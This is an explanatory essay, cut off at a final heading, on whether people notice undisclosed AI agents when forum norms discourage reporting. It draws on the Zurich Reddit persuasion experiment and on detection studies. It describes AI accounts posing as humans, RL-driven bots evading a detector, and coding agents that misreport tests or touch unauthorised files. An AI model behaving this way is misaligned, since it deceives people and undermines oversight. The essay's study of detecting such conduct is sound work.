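# Estimating whether people notice AI agents when the norms around them discourage reporting

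## What it means when nobody reports an AI

AI agents are programs built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind ChatGPT) that can carry out a task with little supervision. Some post in online forums under ordinary usernames. Others work for companies, writing code or handling documents alongside human staff. When an agent's posts conceal that it is an AI, or when it does something its operators did not want, the people who deal with it may be the first able to find out.

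The simplest way to estimate how often people notice AI agents is to count complaints. But people complain only if they notice an AI and then decide to tell someone, so a lack of complaints doesn't show whether they failed to notice or noticed and kept quiet. The difference matters because people who can't recognise an AI need labels or detection tools, whereas people who recognise it and keep quiet need an easier way to speak up. An experiment on Reddit in 2024 and 2025 shows how easily the two cases can be confused.

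### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts in r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, they award it a "delta" (∆). The researchers wanted to measure how persuasive LLMs are outside the laboratory, and they did not tell the members or the volunteer moderators about the experiment.

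The extended abstract *Can AI Change Your View?* describes the method. The researchers filtered out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had further trained on past comments that had earned deltas. Each post got 16 draft replies, an LLM judge picked one by knockout tournament, and a semi-automated account posted it after a delay, typically about 15 minutes. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

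Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-aligned ones 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The experiment measured how persuasive the replies were but not whether posters suspected an AI, and nobody asked the posters who they thought they had been arguing with. Even so, the researchers wrote that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments", and took this as a hint that AI-powered botnets (networks of automated accounts under common control) could blend into online communities.

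"Hint" is a careful word, and some of the press was less careful. PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported the researchers as observing that no member questioned the accounts or "suspected" that the posts were not human. This turned an observation about what people wrote into one about what they thought. The researchers had partly done the same when they wrote that their experiment confirmed how hard it is to tell AI text from human text.

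The researchers informed the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university's ethics commission and told the members on 26 April, in a post that begins *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). The post drew about 1,500 comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication. Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The researchers then apologised and promised not to publish. Most of the anger concerned consent, and few people asked whether the remark about users never raising concerns was good evidence.

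### What the researchers could not see

The Zurich team could read the public threads on r/changemyview, but those were a poor place to look for suspicion because members who voiced it there risked breaking a rule.

Near the top of their disclosure post, the moderators assured members that they could discuss the fake accounts without violating Rule 3. *MoMoE* (2025), a paper on AI-assisted moderation, lists the rule in short form as "No bad-faith accusation". The short form does not mention AI, though the full text may have done so at the time. Still, the moderators evidently expected members to think the rule barred them from calling another commenter a bot, or they would have had no reason to reassure anyone. In a debating forum, accusing someone of being an AI comes close to accusing them of arguing in bad faith.

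*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019), a study of the same forum, reports that members were temporarily banned after having three comments removed for rule violations within six months. A notice replaced each removed comment, and only moderators could still read the original text. So a member who suspected an AI risked a penalty by saying so, and the accusation might have left nothing for a researcher to find later. Moderators may never have removed an accusation against the Zurich accounts. But public silence is weaker evidence that nobody noticed in a forum that removes accusations than in one that leaves them up.

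Members could also flag a comment privately to the moderators, who worked through the flags in a queue. Undisclosed AI comments broke Rule 5, and the moderators did follow up suspicions of them. One moderator said in an interview for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman, 2023), a study of 15 Reddit moderators, that the team did not rely on AI-detection tools alone and always tried to talk to the user. A member who kept strictly to the rules would therefore have flagged the comment and written nothing in the thread, and the Zurich team could not see the queue. In their disclosure post, the moderators did not say whether they had received any flags about these accounts.

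At least one member did notice. Logan MacGregor, who was a brand-new moderator when the researchers came forward, had met one of their accounts while he was still an ordinary member. He said on Community Signal, a podcast for people who run online communities, that the account kept turning up in discussions he was part of. He identified it as a bot and took it for a foreign government's misinformation campaign, although its comments made little sense as misinformation. "I feel kind of bad that I didn't report the thing," he said. He did not mention Rule 3. He said that he was not a moderator at the time, and that the moderators might not have had the capacity to act anyway, with tens of thousands of comments a day and a queue that was already backing up.

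MacGregor was speaking after he had learned the truth, and he may have sounded more certain than he had been at the time. He was also wrong about who ran the account. Still, one person like him is enough to disprove the claim that nobody suspected anything, though we can't tell from his story how many others did.

Reddit had also caught some of the accounts. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026), a study of the AI comments that the moderators later released, puts the number of accounts at 34. The moderators could list only 13 that were still active, so 21 had gone. In their post, they said Reddit's administrators had removed these accounts for violating the terms of service. MacGregor said that 13 accounts "got through the Reddit filters" and that Reddit shadow banned a good number of the rest, which let them keep posting but hid their posts from other users. 404 Media reported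 that Reddit did not know about the experiment, so its filters were probably reacting to spam-like behaviour rather than identifying the accounts as AI. It is unclear whether user complaints played a part. Either way, the botnet lost well over half its accounts, so it did not blend in very well, and users could not have noticed comments from shadow-banned accounts because they could not see them.

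Readers could see a pattern in the visible comments only by running into the same account repeatedly, as MacGregor did. Jaidka and Ahmed had an LLM label the rhetoric of 1,532 of the comments. It labeled 93% as disagreeing or correcting, 75% as appealing to outside sources and 65% as appealing to personal experience. Earlier studies of human replies on the forum had found no claim to authority in most of them. The difference is large, but the comparison is with published figures, not with human replies from the same threads. It also compares whole sets of comments, which no single thread would show. The 1,532 comments sat in 1,515 threads, so someone reading one thread would usually have met only one AI comment, of a couple of hundred words.

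### From exposure to report

A report requires three steps. First, somebody must be exposed to a real case, by reading the AI's comment or seeing what the model did. Second, that person must notice, which here means believing, based on what they saw, that a participant is an AI or that a model has misbehaved. Third, they must report it, which includes any act that makes the belief known to others, such as a public remark, a flag to moderators or a message to a safety team.

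Call the share of exposed people who notice the noticing rate, d. Call the share of those noticers who report the reporting rate, r. The share of exposed people who report is then the product:

reports per exposed person = d × r

Suppose 1,000 people read an AI's comments in one forum, 400 of them realise it is an AI, and 8 of those 400 say so. The share who notice, d, is 40%, and the share of those who report it, r, is 2%. In a second forum, only 8 of 1,000 readers realise, and all 8 say so, so d is 0.8% and r is 100%. Both forums produce eight reports, so anyone who sees only the reports would judge the two groups equally perceptive, even though readers in the first forum noticed the AI fifty times as often.

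Not everyone who notices an AI agent reports it, so a count of reports gives only a lower bound on how many people noticed. If eight of 1,000 readers report an AI, at least 0.8% noticed it, but all 1,000 could have. If nobody reports one, the lower bound is zero, which gives no information about how many noticed.

The formula leaves out false reports. People also accuse humans of being AIs, and members who accuse freely will identify some real AIs by luck, which is why psychologists separate sensitivity (how well a person tells the two apart) from criterion (how much evidence the person wants before saying "AI"). The formula also assumes that the person counting sees every report. The Zurich researchers saw only public remarks, and perhaps only those that moderators had not removed, so their count of zero is evidence about a quantity smaller than d × r.

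### Zero reports in 478 cases

To estimate how much we can learn from the absence of reports, we can assume, generously, that the Zurich team would have seen every report. We can also treat each of the 478 posts the team analysed as an independent case in which one person, the original poster, read one AI comment and could have reported it.

If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)^n. For large n, this chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if the event never happens in n cases, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which statisticians call the "rule of three". For 478 cases, the limit is 3/478, or about 0.6%.

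That is a tight limit on d × r, but finding the limit on d requires dividing by r, which nobody measured. If every noticer reports, at most 0.6% of the posters noticed that they were arguing with a machine. If one noticer in ten reports, the figure could be 6%, and if one in a hundred does, it could be about 63%. If fewer than about one in 160 reports, the lack of reports is consistent with every poster having noticed.

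Those are the largest values consistent with zero reports, and smaller values fit the result better. If 30% of the posters noticed and 1% of those who noticed reported it, an experiment with 478 independent cases would produce no reports about one time in four.

The number 478 is itself open to question. The team commented on 1,061 posts and then discarded those that had disappeared by the time of the analysis. In the abstract they did not go into who had deleted them or why. (A poster who smelled a bot might well delete the whole thread, so the missing posts need not resemble the rest.) Their statement that users never raised concerns covers the whole intervention, though, and not only the 478. Comments are a different unit again. MacGregor spoke of 1,700 of them, and The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gave the exact figure as 1,783.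 The archive of 1,532 that Jaidka and Ahmed studied is smaller, even though it takes in five subreddits. The limit moves a good deal with the choice:

| What counts as one independent case | Number | Upper limit on d × r | Upper limit on d if one noticer in 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 1,783 | 0.17% | 17% |
| Posts commented on | 1,061 | 0.28% | 28% |
| Posts analysed | 478 | 0.63% | 63% |
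| Accounts still active at disclosure | 13 | 21% | none |

(For the 13 accounts 3/n is too rough, and the table uses the exact solution.)

The last row is there because the cases were not independent. A few dozen accounts wrote all the comments, using the same models and selection procedure. A reader who has accepted an account as human will probably assume its next comment is human too, and a style that convinces one reader may convince most. Hundreds of comments from 13 accounts therefore provide much less evidence than hundreds of separate tests would, though likely more than 13 would.

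A larger audience, by contrast, would lower the upper limit on d × r. Each thread had other readers besides the original poster, though MacGregor could not say how many. If ten people had independently read the AI comment on each of the 478 posts, there would have been 4,780 chances for a report, and the lack of reports would put d × r below about 0.06%. If one in a hundred people who noticed the AI reported it, d could then be no higher than about 6%. But people in one thread are not independent of one another either, because they see the same comment and see that nobody else has objected.

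No single n is right for the Zurich experiment, and the 63% should not be quoted as an estimate of how many people noticed. It shows how much the estimate of d can change when r is unknown. A larger version of the experiment would lower the limit on d × r, but r would still be unknown. Estimating d requires either independent evidence about r or a way to measure d that doesn't rely on reports.

### Staff who work with AI models

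The same arithmetic applies inside companies that build or use AI models. An engineer may see that a coding agent's summary lists tests the agent never ran, or that the agent changed files it had no permission to touch. The engineer can write to the safety team, complain to a colleague, or correct the work and move on. If the safety team hears nothing, d or r may be low, as on Reddit, or the model may have done nothing wrong. The r/changemyview researchers eventually confessed, which established that there was something to notice, but a company may have no such confession. Its staff also risk more than a removed comment, because their employer knows their names and may not welcome a report that delays a product. However, a company can keep logs of what its models did and who was working with them, find the cases of real misbehaviour in those logs, and ask the people who were there what they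 saw.

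## Telling apart the ability to notice and the readiness to say so

When a safety team asks an engineer whether a coding agent misbehaved, a "no" can mean that the engineer saw nothing wrong, or that something looked odd but not odd enough to mention. Psychologists separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, which they adapted from radar engineering in the 1950s. It provides separate estimates of sensitivity (how well someone can tell misbehavior from normal behavior) and the criterion (how much evidence they need before they report it).

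### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

The calculation needs people's answers about both AIs and humans. The hit rate, H, is the share of AIs that people call AIs, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of humans that they call AIs.

The theory assumes that every conversation leaves a person with an impression of how machine-like the other party was, which can be placed on a scale. Impressions vary because some humans write stiffly and some AIs write loosely. In the simplest version, the impressions left by humans form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and those left by AIs form an identical curve higher up the scale. The distance between the two centres is the sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d prime" and distinct from the noticing rate d). If d′ is 0, the curves coincide and nobody can do better than guess.

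A person says "AI" when the impression passes some point on the scale. The criterion, c, is the distance from the midpoint between the two curves to that point. A positive c means the person leans towards saying "human".

Nobody can observe the curves, but the two rates are enough to work out both numbers. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, give the standard formulas:

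d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from its centre. Half the curve lies below the centre, so z(50%) is 0. About 16% lies more than one standard deviation below it, so z(16%) is −1. Similarly, z(2.3%) is −2 and z(0.13%) is −3.

Suppose a researcher privately asks forum members whether accounts they have talked to are AIs, and they label 50% of the AIs and 16% of the humans as AI. On the forum, where an accusation can get them banned, the same members label 2.3% of the AIs and 0.13% of the humans as AI.

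| Setting | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked privately | 50% | 16% | 0 − (−1) = 1 | −½(0 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Accusing is costly | 2.3% | 0.13% | −2 − (−3) = 1 | −½(−2 − 3) = 2.5 |

The hit rate has fallen by more than 90% because the members' criterion for reporting an AI has changed, but they can tell AIs from humans exactly as well as before.

The stricter criterion also makes public accusations more accurate than private suspicions. If the forum has as many AIs as humans, about 75% of private suspicions are right, compared with about 94% of public accusations. Wrong suspicions tend to rest on weaker evidence, so a strict criterion keeps a larger share of them private. A moderator who sees that accusations are nearly always correct might conclude that members are good at spotting AIs, but members speak up only in the most obvious cases.

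A high criterion doesn't prove that people are afraid to speak, because someone who believes that AIs are rare should also want strong evidence before calling an account an AI. With a d′ of 1, a person who thinks that about one account in 13 is an AI, and who only wants to be right as often as possible, should set c at 2.5 even if accusations carry no penalty. To show that a norm is keeping people quiet, a researcher has to compare what similar people say in private and in public about the same accounts.

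Public accusations alone are also too rare to give a good estimate of d′. In 1,000 judgments about humans, a false alarm rate of 0.13% amounts to about one accusation. If there were three, the estimate of d′ would drop from 1 to about 0.75. If there were none, z(F) would be minus infinity and the formula would give no usable answer. Researchers usually add half a case to each count, which keeps the result finite but adds no information. So d′ cannot be estimated from the silence on r/changemyview.

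### Suspicion where there is no AI

Both formulas use F, so a study has to include people who met no AI. False suspicions among them can be common and can increase quickly.

Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, studied a crisis helpline in India where trained human counsellors answer WhatsApp messages. They used an LLM to search 75,777 conversations and found 1,157 (1.5%) in which the client suspected that the counsellor was an AI. The monthly share rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. Clients tended to become suspicious when a counsellor left a question unanswered, repeated a phrase, wrote something impersonal or replied slowly. Most of the suspicion was probably false, though a few clients may have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the conversations, and Shah and colleagues could not rule out that some counsellors had secretly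 used AI.

If the helpline had introduced AI counsellors in March 2025 and compared that month's rate of suspicion with the rate in June 2024, it would have concluded that clients noticed the AI in an extra 1.8% of conversations, even if no client had. The comparison group therefore has to talk to humans during the same period, on the same platform, and answer the same questions.

With such a group, a researcher can calculate the excess suspicion, which is the share of people who suspect an AI when one is present minus the share who suspect one when none is:

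excess suspicion = H − F

In the forum example, the difference is 34 percentage points in private and about 2 points in public. Unlike d′, it changes with the criterion, so it measures how much suspicion an AI causes in a particular setting rather than how perceptive people are.

The subtraction also removes some people who noticed. It takes out all of the 16% of members in the private survey who would have suspected a human too, but some of them may have had good grounds this time. A habitual sceptic who sees a teammate produce 200 polished words in two seconds and concludes that it is an AI has noticed an AI, yet adds nothing to the excess. The noticing rate in the example could therefore be anywhere from 34% to 50%. One way to choose a figure in that range is to assume that people who don't notice the AI still suspect it at the same rate as people who met a human. Then H = d + (1 − d)F,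 where d is the noticing rate, which gives d = (H − F)/(1 − F) = 0.34/0.84, or about 40%.

Excess suspicion is also a net figure. A fluent AI may reassure some people who would have suspected a clumsy human, and each of them offsets one person the AI made suspicious. An excess of zero can therefore mean that the AI changed nobody's suspicions, or that it made some people suspicious and reassured an equal number.

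### Asking everyone for a verdict

If a researcher asks everybody for a private judgment, people no longer have to decide whether to speak up. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, did this with 786 people in online teams of three. Each team chatted by text for ten minutes about a survival exercise, the plot of a film or a moral dilemma involving a self-driving car. Some teams had one or two AI members with names like Kevin and Stuart, and nobody told the participants that a teammate might be an AI. Afterwards, each participant marked both teammates as "Human", "AI" or "Not sure".

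The participants answered "AI" for 31.7% of the AIs and 27.6% of the humans. Yan and colleagues put d′ at 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval only just includes zero, so the participants may have had a very slight ability to tell the two apart. The percentages count "Not sure" as not answering "AI". Excluding those answers raises them to 38% and 33% but hardly changes d′. In the teams with two humans and one AI, which allow the fairest comparison, d′ was even closer to zero.

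Yan and colleagues also calculated a d′ for each participant. Because these values clustered around zero, they concluded that no skilled minority was obscured by the average. Two judgments per person are weak evidence for that conclusion. Many participants had also met only AIs or only humans, so their answers can't show how well they could distinguish the two.

The conversations contained enough information to identify the AIs. A statistical model that used features of the chat picked out the AI in 95% of the teams with two humans and one AI, where guessing would succeed a third of the time. In those teams, the AIs used fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), a more varied vocabulary, a more positive tone and a more conversational style. Participants tended to read a conversational style as a sign of a human, although the AIs were more conversational. They were also more likely to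 say that teammates who replied quickly were AIs, although speed did not reliably distinguish AIs from humans in those teams. The comparison slightly favors the model because, unlike the participants, it had learned from examples with the right answers attached.

People detect AI better when they know it is present and can compare it with a human. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (*Beyond pass or fail*, 2026) showed more than 3,800 people short stories about deception, irony or misunderstanding, each with two answers to a question about it, one by a human and one by a GPT model. Some participants had to pick the AI's answer and others the human's. This forced-choice design largely removes the reluctance to say "AI", because one of the two answers is always the AI's. With answers from GPT-4, d′ was 1.36 for people looking for the AI and 1.10 for people looking for the human. With GPT-5, it fell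 to 0.77 and 0.27.

Zhao and colleagues asked whether people fail to recognize AI text because it contains no clues or because they don't use them. A simple classifier using features such as length, typos and punctuation separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98% accuracy and from GPT-5's with 93%. Some of the clues had gone from GPT-5's answers, but most of the information remained. GPT-5, given the same task, reached a d′ of about 2. The low human scores are therefore due more to readers not using the clues than to a lack of clues in the text.

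The gap between 0.77 and 0.27 is odd, because picking the AI's answer from a pair also settles which answer is the human's, yet the people asked to find the human did much worse. Even a forced choice, then, doesn't measure ability independently of how the researcher words the question. The difference between these scores and those of Yan and colleagues also can't show how much knowing about the AI helps, because Yan and colleagues told their agents to write casually and make occasional mistakes. That would have removed some of the clues that readers of the GPT-5 answers could use.

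Some studies report only the share of judgments that were wrong, which mixes ability and readiness together again. The University of Notre Dame's *AI Among Us* describes a 2024 experiment in which humans and bots discussed politics in three four-day rounds on a private copy of the social network Mastodon. The bots ran on GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. The participants knew that some accounts were bots, and they were wrong about which ones 58% of the time. People who can tell bots from humans can still do worse than a coin toss, which is wrong half the time, if they are reluctant to call an account a bot. If 60% of the accounts in a discussion are bots, people with a d′ of 1 who use the strict criterion from the forum example will miss nearly all the bots and be wrong 59% of the time.

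*Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) compares people with automated detectors, using a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with accounts for 225 people and 80 bots. A program trained by trial and error controlled the bots and tried to spread opinions on subjects such as a wealth tax while evading an automatic detector. At the end of each day, participants listed the accounts they suspected of being bots and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Only 86 of the 225 took an active part.

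Together the participants listed 42 of the 80 bots at least once, and they did not improve over the five days. Bots made up 47% of the accounts with a single report and 86% of those with four, so agreement between participants was informative. But 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots, received no reports. La Gatta and colleagues argue that this happened because people judged only a small part of the network, not because they were cautious. That is plausible, since the bonus gave people a reason to name the bots they had spotted. However, the participants listed suspects and did not give a verdict on every account they had seen. A bot missing from the lists may have had no human readers, or its readers may have taken it for a person or had doubts and left it out.

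One automated detector in the comparison labeled every account a bot, so it caught all the bots but also flagged all the humans. A hit rate therefore means little without a false alarm rate. Human reports were more precise than those of any detector that had not been retrained on data from the experiment. People and detectors tended to flag different accounts, and combining the two worked better than using either alone.

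### Suspicion that begins with the question

Asking everybody gets answers from people who would not have spoken up on their own. But when the form offers "AI" as an answer, people learn from it that their teammate might have been one, and some will suspect this for the first time while filling in the form.

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, tested what people think when nobody raises the possibility that AI wrote a message. They showed 647 Americans an email from a fictional sender, Alex, such as a thank-you note to a friend or an application for a job as a nanny. ChatGPT had written every email. They told one group that Alex had written the email unaided, a second that a chatbot had written all of it, and a third that it could be either, and they told a fourth group nothing. Everyone rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and diligence, and Zhu and Molnar combined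 the ratings into a score with an average near zero.

| What participants knew | Average rating of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote it | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote it | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing | 0.43 |

People who believed that a chatbot had written the email thought much less of Alex. Those who knew nothing rated Alex as highly as those who believed that Alex had written it, so they showed no sign of suspicion. Merely mentioning the possibility of AI lowered the rating. Zhu and Molnar estimated how much suspicion this implied by treating the "could be either" rating as a weighted average of the two certain ones:

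p = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.2

On that reading, people in the third group thought there was about a one-in-five chance that the chatbot had written the email. The same calculation for the group that knew nothing gives a figure slightly below zero.

Inexperience with chatbots doesn't explain the result, as 46% of participants said they had used one to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reports that Zhu and Molnar got the same result when they repeated the experiment seven months later with 654 new participants and different messages, including a dating profile and an apology for cancelling dinner. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else.

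Zhu and Molnar did not ask participants directly whether they suspected anything, which would have spoiled the test. They inferred suspicion from ratings, which also depend on how suspicious people must be before they let it affect their answers. They point out that people may give Alex the benefit of the doubt because wrongly blaming an honest sender feels worse than trusting a dishonest one. Some participants may therefore have been more suspicious than their ratings imply. The emails were also hypothetical and asked for no reply, whereas someone in a long online argument has more evidence and perhaps more reason to be suspicious.

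Even so, the contrast with direct questions is large. Yan and colleagues' participants called 28% of their human teammates AIs when a form offered them the option. On the Indian helpline, where nobody asked, clients raised the possibility of an AI in 1.5% of conversations. The settings differ, so being asked can't explain the whole gap, but it probably explains some of it, because some clients must have had doubts that they kept to themselves.

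Some questions reveal the answer. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), a study of video calls, researchers told participants that they had just been talking to an AI, then asked how long it had taken them to realise it, "if at all". Participants could say that they had not realised, but someone who had only found the face on the call slightly stiff now knew why, and could easily misremember that as the moment they realised.

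Asking the same question of a comparison group who met only humans solves only part of this problem. Subtracting that group's suspicions removes those that the question prompted without real evidence, but not those that it helped people form from real evidence. For example, the question might lead someone to think back over a chat, remember that a teammate never made a typo and decide for the first time that it was an AI. That person would add to the excess suspicion, even though they would have had nothing to report without the question.

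Asking people directly whether they noticed an AI can make the reporting rate look too low. Suppose 10% of a forum's members notice an AI on their own, 2% report it, and 40% say yes when a researcher asks whether they noticed. The true reporting rate is 2/10, or 20%. A researcher who used the answers to the direct question would calculate 2/40, or 5%, and would blame the forum's norms for the silence of people who had not suspected anything at the time.

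### Knowledge that people don't know they have

Research on vision suggests that people who answer "no" to a fair question asked in private may still have noticed what was in front of them. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people concentrate on a task and fail to report something obvious, most famously a person in a gorilla suit walking through a basketball game. Psychologists have often measured this by asking people whether they noticed anything unusual and assuming that those who said no saw nothing.

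Nartker and colleagues checked this in five online experiments with about 25,000 people. In the first, participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared at the edge of the display for a fifth of a second. Of the 374 people in the analysis, 107 said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told these 107 people that there had been a line and asked whether it was on the left or right. 64% answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing (d′ = 0.51). In a later experiment, people who had missed a shape that crossed the screen for five seconds still did slightly better than chance when asked about its colour and form, but not when asked which side it had been on.

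Nartker and colleagues measured a false alarm rate in three of the experiments by putting the same questions to some participants who were shown no extra object. In the largest, 71% of the people who were shown a shape said they had noticed something, as did 7% of those who were not, which gives a d′ of 2.01 and a criterion of 0.45. The criterion was 0.31 and 0.85 in the other two, so people leaned towards "no" in all three. They answered anonymously about a coloured shape, with no forum rules to break or colleagues to offend. Nartker and colleagues suggest that they may have doubted whether what they saw counted as unusual, or feared that a "yes" would suggest they had neglected the task. If people hold back this much when almost nothing is at stake, a private survey about AI agents will also miss some of those who noticed, and its criterion can't be treated as unbiased when measuring the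 effect of a norm.

In objections published alongside the paper, one reviewer used the extra question to estimate how many people who said they had seen nothing had in fact seen something. In the first experiment, 39 of the 107 people who said they had seen nothing chose the wrong side, so about 39 others were presumably right by luck, which leaves 29 who knew something. Counting those 29 as having noticed lowers the share who missed the line from 29% to 21%. In the other experiments the correction was mostly smaller, and most of the people who said they had seen nothing apparently had seen nothing.

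The same reviewer doubted the most striking result, which was that even the 204 people who were "highly confident" of having noticed nothing beat chance. Of these, 18 then said that they were also highly confident about which side the line had been on, which suggests that they misread a question. Fourteen of the 18 were right, and the reviewer expected the effect to disappear without them. (Taking out a set of people who were mostly right would lower any group's score, of course.)

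A second reviewer asked whether the correct answers showed awareness at all. In studies of subliminal priming, people who insist they are guessing can still answer questions about a word better than chance, even when it flashed by too fast to read. Nartker and colleagues replied that awareness comes in degrees, so it makes little sense to sort people by whether they saw the line. They tentatively regard a deliberate, correct answer about an object as evidence of some awareness.

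Studies of AI agents can leave that dispute open, because noticing an AI means believing that it is one. Someone who didn't believe any teammate was an AI, and who picked the right one only after learning that one of the three was, had not noticed it. That person had nothing to report, so their silence isn't evidence about the forum's norms. Counting them as having noticed would make people look more secretive than they are.

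If many people could pick out the AI once prompted, a platform might get more reports by asking members now and then whether an account seems human. Similarly, if an engineer felt that an agent's summary was a bit too tidy but moved on, a routine question about whether the tests really ran might turn that feeling into a belief and lead the engineer to report it.

Whether people have this kind of hidden knowledge about AIs is not yet clear. Yan and colleagues' participants could hardly tell which teammates were AIs, but on a seven-point scale of humanness they rated the AIs 5.10 and the humans 5.40, a statistically significant difference. They may have noticed something different about the AIs without concluding that they were AIs. They may also have rated the AIs lower out of dislike, because half of the agents were instructed to disagree with their team. Participants trusted the agreeable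 agents slightly more than they trusted humans, and the argumentative ones much less.

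## Why people who notice stay silent

A forum member who believes an account is an AI may do some good by reporting it, but may suffer for it if they are wrong. Whether they report it depends on how sure they are and how much each outcome matters to them. Writing the decision as a comparison of these two outcomes shows what lowers the reporting rate, r, and who stops reporting first.

### How sure a person has to be

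Let p be the person's confidence that the case is real, V the value of being right, E the effort of reporting, and L the penalty for a false accusation. The person reports if the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

p × V > E + (1 − p) × L

Collecting the terms that contain p gives the lowest confidence at which a report is worth making:

p > (E + L) / (V + L)

Suppose a person gains 10 points for a correct report, loses 2 for a false accusation, and spends 1 point of effort either way. Reporting is then worthwhile only if they are more than 3/12, or 25%, sure that the account is an AI agent. If moderators start suspending people for false accusations and the loss rises to 20, the threshold rises to 21/30, or 70%.

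The penalty for a false accusation can be high even where moderators do nothing, because a decent person also considers the harm to the accused. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a deaf woman named Campbell who struggled to communicate as a child and came to rely on writing. When she posts on Reddit, people tell her that the thoughts and the writing are not hers. People who have read stories like hers may want more evidence before accusing a stranger.

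Many forums forbid accusations altogether, so a member can be punished for a correct one. This penalty, R, is the same whether or not the accusation is correct, so we add it to the effort, E, and the threshold becomes (E + R + L) / (V + L). The table keeps V at 10 and E at 1. The last column assumes that confidence among the people who noticed the AI is spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| How the person reports | R | L | Confidence needed | Share of noticers who report |
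|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private flag | 0 | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| Public remark, no rule | 0 | 5 | 40% | 100% |
| Public remark, false accusations punished | 0 | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| Public remark, all accusations punished mildly | 6 | 5 | 80% | 40% |
| Public remark, all accusations punished severely | 10 | 5 | over 100% | 0% |

The numbers are invented, but the difference between the third row and the last doesn't depend on them. A penalty for wrong accusations can silence only people with doubts, because someone who is certain doesn't expect to be wrong, while a ban on all accusations can silence even a member who has proof.

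The threshold also determines the criterion, c, from signal detection theory. In the simple version with two bell curves, a person who reports above a confidence of p has

c = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(b / (1 − b))] / d′

where b is the share of accounts that the person believes are AIs. With a d′ of 1 and b at 50%, raising the threshold from 25% to 70% moves c from −1.1 to 0.85. Because a belief that AIs are rare raises c as well, two forums with the same rules can have very different reporting rates.

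### Four reasons for silence

A rule against accusing raises R, and it should mainly affect public remarks. It silences people who know the rules and have something to lose, such as long-standing members, while newcomers and throwaway accounts keep making accusations. If the rule causes their silence, the same members should still flag accounts privately and speak more freely in a similar forum without the rule.

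Fear of being wrong raises L. It silences the people who are least sure, so the remaining reports should be unusually accurate. It also affects private flags if moderators can see who sent them. Stronger evidence should make unsure people more likely to report, but it would have little effect on someone who is already certain and stays silent because of a rule.

Other people stay silent because they expect a report to change nothing, which lowers V. The Reddit member Logan MacGregor, who recognised one of the Zurich accounts and didn't report it, said the moderators might have lacked the capacity to act. Moderators also often have no rule to enforce. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues, 2024) covers 227,737 Reddit communities, of which only 1.2% had a rule about AI in November 2024, although 17.1% of the largest 1% did. In communities without one, a member who flagged an AI comment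 would have had to object to something else about it. This kind of silence should be most common among people whose earlier reports led to no action, however sure they are that they have noticed an AI this time.

A report also changes nothing if somebody else has already made it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N people are all certain that an account is an AI, each of them gains V if anyone reports it, and whoever reports pays E. In the equilibrium where everyone behaves alike, each person reports with a probability r that makes reporting and waiting equally attractive:

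(1 − r)^(N − 1) = E / V

With V at 10 and E at 1, r is 90% for two witnesses, 23% for ten and 2.3% for a hundred. The chance that nobody reports goes up much more slowly, from 1% to 8% to 10%. So waiting for others can make r tiny in a large forum, but it rarely produces complete silence. If a hundred people had recognised the AI in each of the Zurich threads, and had held back only for this reason, about nine threads in ten would have contained a report. (The model is tidier than a forum, where nobody knows how many others have noticed.)

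Indifference also lowers V. Someone who doesn't mind talking to an AI, perhaps because it gave a useful answer, may see nothing to complain about. Removing the rule, protecting the reporter's identity or promising that moderators will act should not make such a person more likely to report the AI, though they would probably mention it readily if asked. A study of reports can't distinguish them from someone who never noticed.

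These explanations can all apply to the same person, and a count of reports can't separate them. A study can separate them by varying the rule, the strength of the evidence, the number of witnesses or the promised response across groups, then comparing who reports in each group.

### Rules that move reports out of public view

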